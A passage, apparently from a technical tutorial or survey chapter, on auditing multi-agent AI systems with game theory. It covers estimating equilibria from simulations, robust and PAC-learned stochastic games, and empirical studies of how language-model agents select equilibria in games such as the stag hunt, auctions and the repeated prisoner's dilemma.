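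Even comparisons between agents can depend on the search for an exploiter. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tests agents for the board game Diplomacy by putting one exploiter against six copies of the same agent. With one type of exploiter, agents from two new training methods looked harder to exploit than an agent trained by supervised learning. The ranking was less clear when each agent faced the best exploiter found for it.

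When a search finds a profitable deviation, an auditor should look at what the deviating agent does before reporting its gain. In Go, the responder learned to beat an AlphaZero agent that had won every game against two established programs. It steered the game to a position that AlphaZero wrongly evaluated as a win under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and declared AlphaZero the winner, so the deviation was profitable only in the simulator.

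To find out how much evidence a failed search provides, the auditor can give one agent a deliberate weakness of known size and see whether the search finds it. The report should also state how much computing the search used, because a company with more to gain from a deviation could search for longer. The board-game searches used 68 specialised chips for a day.

### Estimating payoffs by running the agents

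Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces the written game model with a simulator. The analyst chooses candidate strategies for each player, runs combinations of them, called profiles, and uses the average results as payoffs. The survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) points out that checking one profile takes far fewer runs than estimating the whole game. The analyst needs only that profile and those in which a single player has switched strategy. Five agents with ten candidate policies each have 100,000 profiles, but checking one requires simulating only 46. A language-model agent counts as one candidate even if it randomises internally. Alternative candidates could be other prompts, other models or a simple script that always waits.

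The test can find a profitable deviation only if it is among the candidate strategies. Wellman and colleagues simulate three bidders in three consecutive auctions, who bid 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 times what each item is worth to them. If all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2 and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so the profile looks stable because any switch loses at least 7.3. But a bidder who switches to 0.4 earns 50.5, a loss of only 1.0. Adding candidates can never lower the measured gain from the best deviation, and strategies that nobody included may still raise it.

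Random variation adds another error. If payoffs lie in a range of width c, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of m independent runs is within ε of the true payoff with probability at least 1 − α, provided that

m ≥ c² · ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

In the shared-tool game, each run gives an agent a payoff of 0 or 1, so c = 1. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs ln(40)/0.005 runs, which rounds up to 738. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 18,445 runs.

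A deviation gain is the difference between two payoffs, so their errors can add up. To measure the gain of 0.10 to within 0.05, the auditor needs both payoffs to within 0.025. Replacing ln(2/α) with ln(4/α) makes the guarantee cover both payoffs at once and gives 3,506 runs for each. The example with five agents involves 50 payoffs, which raises the number to 6,081 runs for each of the 46 profiles, or about 280,000 in total. If the auditor instead trains a responder and keeps its best version, the auditor should measure that version's payoff on fresh runs, because the runs used to select it will tend to overstate its payoff.

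These bounds are often much too cautious. Wellman and colleagues estimate a small auction game from only 20 runs per profile, where even a bound that accounts for variance allows payoff errors of 5.63. When they resample the recorded payoffs many times, the deviation gain of the estimated equilibrium is at most 0.72 in 95% of the resamples, and its true value is 0.01. However, resampling doesn't give a guarantee, and neither method corrects for differences between the simulator and the real system. Those differences require the robust checks in the next section.

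In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) obtain a guarantee that covers all deviations instead of a list of candidates. Their algorithm tries every joint action many times in each state it discovers, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated game. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state seen before, which is easy for a grid of cars but hard for agents that have already sent emails. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of about 8 when the number of states doubles, and by a factor of 16 when the number of steps doubles.

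Their algorithm adds punishments to the policies it checks, so it tests something slightly different from what the auditor wants to know. As soon as one agent departs from the plan, the others switch to whatever hurts it most. For the two agents that strictly alternate, the algorithm would find that agent 2 gains nothing by using the tool early, because agent 1 could retaliate by using it again in the second step. The real agent 1 never does that, so agent 2 can gain 0.04. An auditor who wants to test the agents as they are should keep the method for estimating the transition probabilities but fix the other agents' actual policies when computing the best response.

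## Allowing for errors in the model

The deviation gains and collision probabilities so far are exact only if the model's payoffs and transition probabilities are, and an auditor has to estimate both. For language-model agents, the payoffs are usually less certain than the transition probabilities, but errors in them are easier to analyse.

### Errors in the payoffs

Let ûᵢ be player i's payoff in the model and uᵢ its payoff in the real game, and suppose that the two never differ by more than δ on any run. Expected payoffs are averages over runs, so they also differ by at most δ. If σ is an exact equilibrium of the model, then for any alternative strategy σᵢ′,

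uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) + δ ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + δ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2δ.

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium of the model. No player can gain more than 2δ by deviating in the real game, so σ is a 2δ-equilibrium of that game.

Suppose the agents in the shared-tool game also care a little about something the model leaves out, such as saving tokens, and that this never changes a payoff by more than 0.02. Then in any equilibrium of the model, no agent can gain more than 0.04 in reality by deviating. This holds only if the 0.02 limit applies to the payoff for a whole run. An error of 0.02 in every step can add up to 1 over 50 steps, and the bound then rules nothing out if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

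The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the welfare rule selects the same equilibrium in the model and the real game. Suppose two agents exchange customer records over either an encrypted channel or a faster open one, and the exchange works only if both pick the same channel. In the model, each agent gets 2.00 if both use the encrypted channel, 1.99 if both use the open one, and 0 otherwise. Both matching choices are equilibria, and the welfare rule selects the encrypted channel. If the open channel is actually worth 2.01 to each agent, the rule selects the open channel instead, and the predicted probability of exposing the records rises from 0 to 1. The 2δ bound still holds, because both agents using the encrypted channel is an equilibrium of both games.

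Equilibria can also disappear when the model changes slightly. In the public good game, every combination of investments is an equilibrium when the fund is multiplied by exactly 3. At 2.99, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests, although if everyone else invests, a player gains just 3 cents by keeping its 10 euros. The three-car game showed the same sensitivity when one crash payoff crossed −5.

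An auditor can avoid relying on the selection rule by checking all the equilibria. Swapping the two games in the argument above shows that every equilibrium of the real game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the model. So if a safety property holds in all the model's 2δ-equilibria, it holds in every equilibrium of the real game.

In the shared-tool game, payoff errors of 0.02 change the range of outcomes only slightly. An agent gains 0.20 by waiting in the first step if the other agent uses the tool, and 0.64 by using it if the other waits. In the randomised equilibrium, each agent uses the tool with probability 0.64/(0.20 + 0.64) ≈ 0.76. The errors can change each gain by 0.04, so this probability can be as high as 0.68/(0.16 + 0.68) ≈ 0.81. The highest collision probability at any equilibrium then rises from 0.71 to 0.75, and the lowest stays at 0.2.

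### Transition probabilities within intervals

Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to handle, because they affect every later step. To deal with them, He and Parker use robust concurrent stochastic games, which have a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single value for each. Their algorithms cover interval games, where each probability has a lower and an upper limit. In the shared-tool game, an agent's chance of finishing might be between 0.75 and 0.85 when it uses the tool alone, and between 0.15 and 0.25 in a collision. The probability that neither agent finishes in a collision is then between 0.5 and 0.7.

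An adversarial player called nature picks the actual probabilities. A profile σ is a robust ε-equilibrium if no choice by nature gives any player a reason to deviate:

uᵢ(σ, P) ≥ uᵢ((σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ), P) − ε for every player i, every alternative strategy σᵢ′ and every P in the set,

starting from every state. With ε = 0, σ is a robust Nash equilibrium.

Nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and joint action. It can make the tool unreliable in one state and reliable in another, even if the auditor knows that the reliability is always the same. The results can therefore be too pessimistic. The intervals also can't represent uncertainty about whether a transition is possible, since each transition must either be impossible or have a lower limit above zero.

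He and Parker turn the two-player interval game into an ordinary three-player game. After the two original players choose their actions, nature picks the probabilities, and its payoff is minus the sum of theirs. Solving three-player games is slow, but because nature directly opposes the other two players' total, each one-round game reduces to a game with two players. At each state, the algorithm does the following:

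1. For each joint action, find the probabilities that give the players the lowest total. Start with every lower limit, then add the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to their upper limits.
2. Build a one-round game from the resulting payoffs and find its Nash equilibria.
3. Discard any equilibrium from which a player could gain more than ε under some other choice by nature.
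4. Keep the remaining equilibrium with the highest total.

In the last step of the shared-tool game, the lower limits after a collision are 0.15 for each agent finishing and 0.5 for neither finishing. The remaining 0.2 is assigned to neither finishing, so each agent finishes with probability 0.15. Working back to the first step gives finishing probabilities of about 0.79 for agent 1 and 0.60 for agent 2 if agent 1 goes first. These sum to 1.39, compared with 1.52 in the exact model. This profile is a robust equilibrium. Whatever nature does, agent 2 finishes with probability at least 0.60 if it waits and at most 0.59 if it uses the tool at once.

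Step 3 is necessary because the probabilities with the lowest total may not be the ones that tempt a player to deviate. He and Parker give this example, in which p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both play B, the total is 1 + p, so nature minimizes it by picking p = 0.2, and the payoffs are 0.4 and 0.8. Neither player gains by switching to A at that value, but at p = 0.4, player 2 gets only 0.6 and could get 0.7 by switching. The filter computes each player's highest deviation gain over all values of p, which is 0.1 for player 2, and discards the profile if ε is smaller than that. A reported payoff also isn't a guarantee for that player. Player 2's payoff is 0.8 when the total is lowest, but it can fall to 0.6.

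Checking only the robust equilibria of the shared-tool game would make it look safer to an auditor than it is. There are two, one with each agent going first. The agents collide only if the first one fails, which happens with probability at most 0.25, so both equilibria just meet the server owner's limit. The randomised equilibrium isn't robust, because it depends on using the tool and waiting being equally good, and a small change in the probabilities upsets that balance. But for any true probabilities within the intervals, the real game has its own randomised equilibrium, in which the agents collide more than half the time. Robust equilibria are useful to a designer who wants strategies that stay stable despite errors, but showing that all of them are safe doesn't show that every equilibrium of the real game is safe.

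A game can have no robust equilibrium even though it has an ordinary equilibrium for every exact choice of probabilities. Suppose an agent can use either of two tools, each of which works with probability between 0.75 and 0.85. Picking the better tool is optimal, but the auditor doesn't know which one that is, and no single strategy is optimal for every possible pair of probabilities. Choosing at random with equal odds limits the deviation gain to 0.05, so a robust ε-equilibrium exists once ε is at least 0.05. If nothing passes the filter, He and Parker's algorithm stops. The auditor should then collect more data or accept a larger ε, since the failure may only reflect uncertainty about the tools.

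### The computing cost of robustness

He and Parker added interval games to PRISM-games and tested them on existing benchmarks, mostly by letting each probability vary by 0.01 in either direction. Worst-case (zero-sum) checks on models with up to 2.2 million states took at most about twice as long as they did without intervals. The check on the largest model was faster with intervals because the values converged in fewer iterations.

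Equilibrium checks slowed down much more. They finished within the two-hour limit for models of up to about 0.4 million states. These are some of the results, with times in seconds:

| Model | States | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Total payoff, exact | Total payoff, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination, 8 steps | 3,970 | 1.0 | 54.7 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Robot coordination, 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,895.6 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
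| ALOHA with a deadline | 413,035 | 4.0 | 3,306.2 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Medium access | 10,591 | 577.6 | 614.5 | 26.10 | 25.88 |
| Medium access | 33,886 | 1,148.0 | 6,109.1 | 34.35 | 34.06 |

The slowdown ranges from 6% to a factor of more than 800, so an auditor can't predict it from the number of states. The effect on payoffs also varies. The total payoff in the ALOHA model barely changes, but in the larger robot model, where two robots try to reach their goals within 12 steps without crashing, an uncertainty of only 0.01 in each probability lowers the total by almost a fifth.

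The tool can also let the players choose the probabilities in their own favour. Running it both ways gives a pessimistic and an optimistic value, which are more informative than a single value when the model's probabilities are only estimates.

### Learning the model with a guarantee

The ±0.01 in those tests was arbitrary. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, derive the uncertainty from data instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result is close to the truth with high probability. Their learner knows the states, the actions, the payoffs and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. It repeats these steps:

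1. Play the game and count how often each joint action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Form a confidence set of all the transition probabilities that are close enough to the observed frequencies. With the settings used here, the true probabilities stay in this set throughout learning with probability at least 97.5%.
3. Calculate Δ, a bound on how far any player's expected payoff in the estimated game can be from its payoff in any game in the set.
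4. If Δ is at most ε/4, search for a robust ε-equilibrium and stop. Otherwise, plan the next runs to reach combinations of states and actions that still lack data.

For a single state and joint action, closeness means the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. After n visits, the permitted distance is

√((2/n) · ln((2^|S| − 2)/α)),

where |S| is the number of states and α is a small allowance for error that shrinks as n grows. Over H steps with rewards of at most R per step, Δ is ½RH² times the largest such distance. In the shared-tool game, with ε = 0.1 and 95% overall confidence, the learner may need to try each joint action in each state more than half a million times.

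The output is either an ε-equilibrium of the real game or a certificate that no exact equilibrium exists. If an exact equilibrium exists, the ε-equilibrium's total payoff is within ε of the best exact one's. Both outputs apply to stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state.

He and Parker explain the certificate using the Nash margin, the smallest amount that any player would lose by deviating. Keeping the same strategy counts as a deviation that loses nothing, so the margin is never positive. It equals the deviation gain with a minus sign, and it is zero at an exact equilibrium.

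The proof resembles the one for payoff errors. A player's expected payoffs in any two games in the confidence set differ by at most 2Δ. By the 2δ bound, an exact equilibrium of the real game has a deviation gain of at most 4Δ in every game in the set. The learner searches only when 4Δ ≤ ε, so that equilibrium would be a robust ε-equilibrium. If the search finds none, the real game has no exact equilibrium.

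This assumes that the solver always finds a robust ε-equilibrium if one exists. Value iteration can fail to converge even in a game with a simple equilibrium, as in the earlier bug-report game, so an auditor should check a certificate by another method before relying on it.

### Hide-or-run

The game Hide-or-run has the same structure as the earlier forbidden-file game and also has no exact equilibrium. A runner hiding behind a hill wants to get home, and an opponent has a single snowball, which corresponds to the scan. The runner gets hit if they run during the throw and gets home if they run at any other time.

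Adding a deadline makes the problem easier to see. Let vₙ be the probability of getting home that the runner can guarantee with n steps left. With one step left, the opponent throws, so v₁ = 0. With more steps, suppose the runner runs with probability r. If the opponent throws, the runner gets home with probability 1 − r, because a runner who was hiding can go home in the next step. If the opponent waits, the probability is r + (1 − r)vₙ₋₁. The best r makes the two equal, which gives

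vₙ = 1/(2 − vₙ₋₁) = (n − 1)/n, with r = 1/n.

With five steps, the runner gets home with probability 0.8 by running with probability 0.2 in the first step. As the deadline moves further away, the runner's chance of success approaches 1, but the probability of running in the first step approaches 0, and the runner cannot get home without running.

For the version without a deadline, He and Parker's learner returned an ε-equilibrium in which the runner hides with probability 0.999, instead of issuing a certificate. This is allowed because any certificate the learner issues must be correct, but it doesn't have to issue one for every game without an exact equilibrium. The missing equilibrium may matter less to an auditor than how long the runner waits. An agent that tries to send a forbidden file with probability 0.001 per step would make no attempt in about 90% of 100-step tests, even though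 it eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.999.

### Results and limits of the learner

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of runs the learner needs is at most proportional to

R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p ε²).

- ε is the tolerance. Halving it quadruples the number of runs.
- H is the number of steps. Errors in the transition probabilities can change payoffs by an amount that grows with H², and reducing an error by some factor takes the square of that factor in data, which gives H⁴.
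- R is the largest reward in a step, and doubling it also quadruples the number of runs.
- |S| · |A| is the number of combinations of states and joint actions to try. The second |S| appears because each combination can lead to many next states, and a longer list of probabilities takes more data to estimate.
- p is the probability of reaching the hardest combination to reach when both players try to get there, under the least favourable transition probabilities. If p is one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times higher than if every combination is certain to be reachable.

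In tests on one small game, the number of runs grew roughly as H^3.94, |S|^1.44, |A|^0.89 and (1/ε)^2.11. The bound overstates the growth with the number of states, |S|, but the number of runs did rise steeply with the number of steps, H, and doubling H took about 15 times as many runs.

He and Parker tested the learner on six games small enough to solve exactly for comparison. Whenever a stationary equilibrium existed, the learned strategies achieved the same value as the exact solver's. In a game called Cyclic Preferences, which has no stationary equilibrium for one of the tested goals, the learner issued a correct certificate in all ten trials. But the learner needed between 13 million and 244 million runs per game, which is possible in a fast simulator but not with language-model agents that take minutes per run.

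Good average coverage of the game is not enough to justify stopping early. In Delayed Coordination, the players must cooperate in three successive states to reach their goal. In one test, the learned strategies achieved a total of 0 for about the first third of training and 1 for most of the rest, reaching the correct total of 2 only near the end. The delay was caused by a single combination of state and actions that was hard to reach. Choosing actions at random took 730 million runs on this game, while the planned exploration took 43 million.

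The method handles only two players, and it controls both while it learns. An auditor with a sandbox can arrange this by replacing the agents with scripts, as long as the environment responds to scripts the same way it responds to agents. The method also needs known payoffs, which is a bigger obstacle with language models. Any error in the payoffs adds twice its size to the tolerance, so if ε is 0.1 and the payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.02, the result is a 0.14-equilibrium. The learner must also be given the possible transitions in advance, so its guarantee doesn't cover a type of failure that nobody thought to include.

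### Robust guarantees without equilibria

An auditor who has no reliable payoffs can ask what a group of agents can guarantee against all the others. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) studies this question when the transition probabilities are uncertain and each agent sees only part of the state. In its example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If only one treats it when the water quality is normal, the quality has a 50% chance of rising and a 50% chance of falling. If these probabilities may be off by 5 percentage points, one company can still limit the risk of low quality in the next step to at most 55%, whatever the other does.

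The framework limits the agents' memory because, with unlimited memory and partial observation, the problem is undecidable even without chance. If each probability can vary independently within a fixed margin and the group doesn't randomise, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Berthon and colleagues also let several transitions depend on the same unknown parameter, such as a tool's reliability, because assuming the worst value separately in each state is too pessimistic. The problem stays in Σ₂ᴾ with a fixed number of such parameters, but their upper bound is much higher when the number is unlimited. They think it is too early to implement robust synthesis for multi-agent systems.

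## Which equilibrium, if any, AI agents reach

An auditor with an exact model still doesn't know which of its equilibria the agents will play, or whether they will play one at all. In the shared-tool game, agent 1 goes first in one equilibrium and agent 2 goes first in another. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium that favours it, both use the tool at once and are certain to collide, and each finishes with probability 0.48. If each plays its part of the equilibrium that favours the other agent, both wait and then collide in the last step, and each finishes with probability 0.20. In every equilibrium computed earlier, each agent finishes with probability at least 0.566. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of how players settle on the same equilibrium.

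### Focal points and the stag hunt

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. If the agents are named "agent 1" and "agent 2" in their prompts, "agent 1 goes first" stands out, and both may settle on it without communicating. A game model leaves out these cues because renaming the players changes nobody's payoff.

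John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria in 1988 that depend only on the payoffs. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses a game of this kind:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
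| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

"Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal does better by hunting hare. That hunter expects 2.5 from hare and 2 from stag. Stag is better only if the other hunts stag with probability above 3/5.

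Reaching the better equilibrium can require each agent to be very confident that the other will cooperate. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose between making a query, which costs 0.10, and working locally. After subtracting that cost, each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Querying is therefore the better choice only if the partner queries with probability above 0.9. If the cost rises above 0.15, "both query" stops being an equilibrium, although both agents would still get more from it than from both working locally as long as the cost is below 0.30.

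Theorists have shown that agents can reach either kind of equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori and colleagues found in 1993 that persistent small shocks can push adapting players towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning*, large populations of learners end up hunting hare in the game above if they are sufficiently risk-averse, and stag if they are sufficiently risk-seeking. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern for trained agents in a repeated stag hunt. The least risk-averse pairs settled on stag and earned about 60 per team, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. However, the stag hunters lost much more when the experimenters disturbed their partner's behaviour. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings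 of simulated learners reached stag, but some ended at hare or at the mixed equilibrium.

These results concern learners with known update rules. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions that selection theories do not show that language-model agents form beliefs as the theories assume.

A query for a welfare-optimal equilibrium of the stag hunt would return "both hunt stag", because its total payoff is 8 and that of "both hunt hare" is 6. The rule of maximizing the total is part of the auditor's query. The agents never see it, and neither agent's payoff is the total. A designer can use the answer as a plan, but an auditor needs separate evidence that these agents tend to choose that equilibrium before using it as a forecast.

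### Copies of the same model

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen language models on single-round games without communication. Each model played against independent copies of itself and knew it was doing so. The researchers told each copy to maximise its own reward, and they rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like coordination. They ran about 53,000 games.

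The paper scores a result 0 if it matches the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, 1 if it is the best joint outcome and −1 if it is the worst. Against this baseline, "beating Nash" often means choosing a better Nash equilibrium. In the paper's opening example, two agents both choose A and get 3 and 2. They would get 1.2 each in the mixed equilibrium, but both choosing A is also an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so any score above 0 means that the agents departed from equilibrium play.

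In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public good game and the battle of the sexes, where both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Results varied widely among the other eleven models, which were open-weight and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public good game. But in games where players gain by choosing different actions, three Gemma models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

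Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the copies' similarity. Two copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to differ. GPT-5.6 Luna did well even when the copies had to differ, which requires some cue to tell them apart. The experimenters queried the copies as player 1 and player 2, so those roles may have served as a focal point.

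The same problem arises in the first step of the shared-tool game. If nothing distinguishes two copies, they use the tool with the same probability y. As long as an unfinished agent always uses it in the last step, the probability of a collision is

y² + 0.2 · 2y(1 − y) + (1 − y)² = 1 − 1.6y(1 − y).

This is never below 0.6, so no pair of indistinguishable copies can meet the server owner's limit of 0.25, however capable the model is. Only copies with different names, prompts or signals can play an equilibrium in which one of them goes first. An auditor should therefore check what information each copy has about its own role before accepting an equilibrium in which the copies act differently.

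Coordination was much weaker in games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions per agent, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below 0 in three of the six kinds of team game. With three actions, most models scored below 0 in nearly every kind. The best performers, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored clearly above 0 only in games where each team needed a target number of agents to choose a given action. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so the decline was shown only for small open-weight models. It is unknown whether the models that did best in pairs would also do badly in teams.

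### Differences between models

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, put 15 models into 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is a two-player game told as a story. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. On average, the models chose the action that maximises total welfare in 61% of cases. Here are the rates for some of the models:

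| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The welfare-optimal and safe actions in the stag hunt each belong to an equilibrium, so the stag hunt column measures which equilibrium a model selects. The prisoner's dilemma column measures departures from equilibrium, because no equilibrium in that game includes cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash best fits the predictions of a welfare-optimal Nash query, since it usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and usually takes the better equilibrium in the stag hunt. DeepSeek V3.2 also usually plays equilibrium strategies, but it prefers the safe equilibrium.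 Claude 4.5 Opus departs from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma by almost always cooperating. An auditor who applied one selection rule to all three models would badly mispredict at least two.

Even when a game gives each player a single best way to play, models may not use it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran sealed-bid auctions with three bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bid can do better than one's true value. As the bidder who valued the item at 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most always won.

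Testing the deviation gain would not distinguish these two models. If the rivals bid 40 and 65, every bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, so 75, 90 and 100 are all best responses. The difference appears only against different rival bids. If one rival bid 95, a bidder who offered 100 would pay 95 for an item worth 90. An auditor who wants to know whether agents bid truthfully should therefore vary the rivals' bids instead of measuring the gain against a single set.

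Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. If each agent takes all of its preferred good, the total value is 400, compared with 300 if they split both goods equally. The agents almost always reached a deal, but the average deal achieved 75% to 84% of the maximum, not much better than the 75% from an equal split. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models.

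### Prompts and framing

Cobben and colleagues found that the wording of a game can change how AI models play it. When they added explicit numerical payoffs to the stories of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of welfare-optimal choices fell by 10.6. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the AI models made the equilibrium choice in 91% of cases. The easiest way for an auditor to test whether agents behave like those in a formal model is to give them the formal model's payoff table, but the table itself may make them more likely to choose the equilibrium. The test should instead use the prompts and documents that the agents will see in deployment.

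The order of the options also affects whether agents coordinate. In the coordination scenarios, where two copies of a model only have to pick the same option, models given explicit payoffs succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points on average. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which suggests they relied more on the content of the options. Two agents that coordinate perfectly in a test may fail in deployment if their tools list the same options in different orders.

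Instructions can have an even larger effect. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. If there are two agents and the whole capacity is worth 2 to each, both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.50 each. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.90 each. But an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35, so two bids of 0.1 are not an equilibrium of a single round.

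Agents instructed to maximise only their immediate payoff converged to the Nash equilibrium. With a second prompt, they lowered their bids and approached the highest possible total. That prompt included an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall, a recommendation to bid low as a signal, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. When agents were instructed only to seek the highest cumulative payoff, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate if given the opportunity, but the second prompt also gave them a strategy for cooperating. The experiment shows that agents can carry out such a strategy, which is weaker evidence that they would find it themselves.

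### Repeated games

Yao and colleagues also studied a Cournot game, in which companies choose how much to produce and every extra unit lowers the price for all of them. When two identical companies play for one round, each produces 5 units and earns 25 in the Nash equilibrium. If each produces 3.75 instead, each earns 28.1. In one run, both agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first agent cut its output.

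The cooperation broke down near the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round the other produced 5.25, its best response to 4.5. In theory, the agents should never have cooperated, because when the last round is known, the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to produce 5 every time. The agents applied this logic only when the end was close. They also failed to cooperate in larger groups when they could see only the group's total output, although nothing else about the other agents' output affected their payoffs.

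*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models in 38 games, with about 827,000 decisions. In ten-round games of cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, and only it comes close to the subgame-perfect prediction throughout. An auditor who stopped testing Gemini 3 Pro one round early would have missed its switch to full defection. A test should therefore run to the same deadline as the real task, and the agents should know the deadline if they would know it in deployment.

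Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, offers a reason to expect equilibrium play after all. The theorem concerns agents that play the same game forever, see every past action and care less about payoffs further in the future. It requires two things of every agent:

- The agent learns to predict how play will continue along the path the game actually takes. For this it is enough that its initial beliefs rule out nothing that can really happen.
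- The agent's plan eventually comes close to a best response to its own predictions.

If both conditions hold, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of what some ε-equilibrium of the remaining game would produce. The measure of closeness gives less and less weight to later rounds. The theorem does not cover some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, and in those games the agents' play may not come close to an equilibrium.

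Language models rarely calculate exact best responses, so Kang instead models an agent that draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by how likely it considers each, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using only one hypothesis is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. An agent that gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10% loses at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain. To ensure this certainty, Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and that the evidence eventually points to that strategy or to one that calls for the same response.

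This list is the weakest part of the argument when the argument is applied to real agents, because an opponent that is also learning follows a complicated strategy that a short list could easily leave out. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so it can't show that agents will be near an equilibrium before a particular task ends. Nor does it predict which equilibrium they will approach. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation backed by a threat if the players are patient enough. Because the result covers only the path that play takes, it doesn't show how agents would respond to a deviation that never happens.

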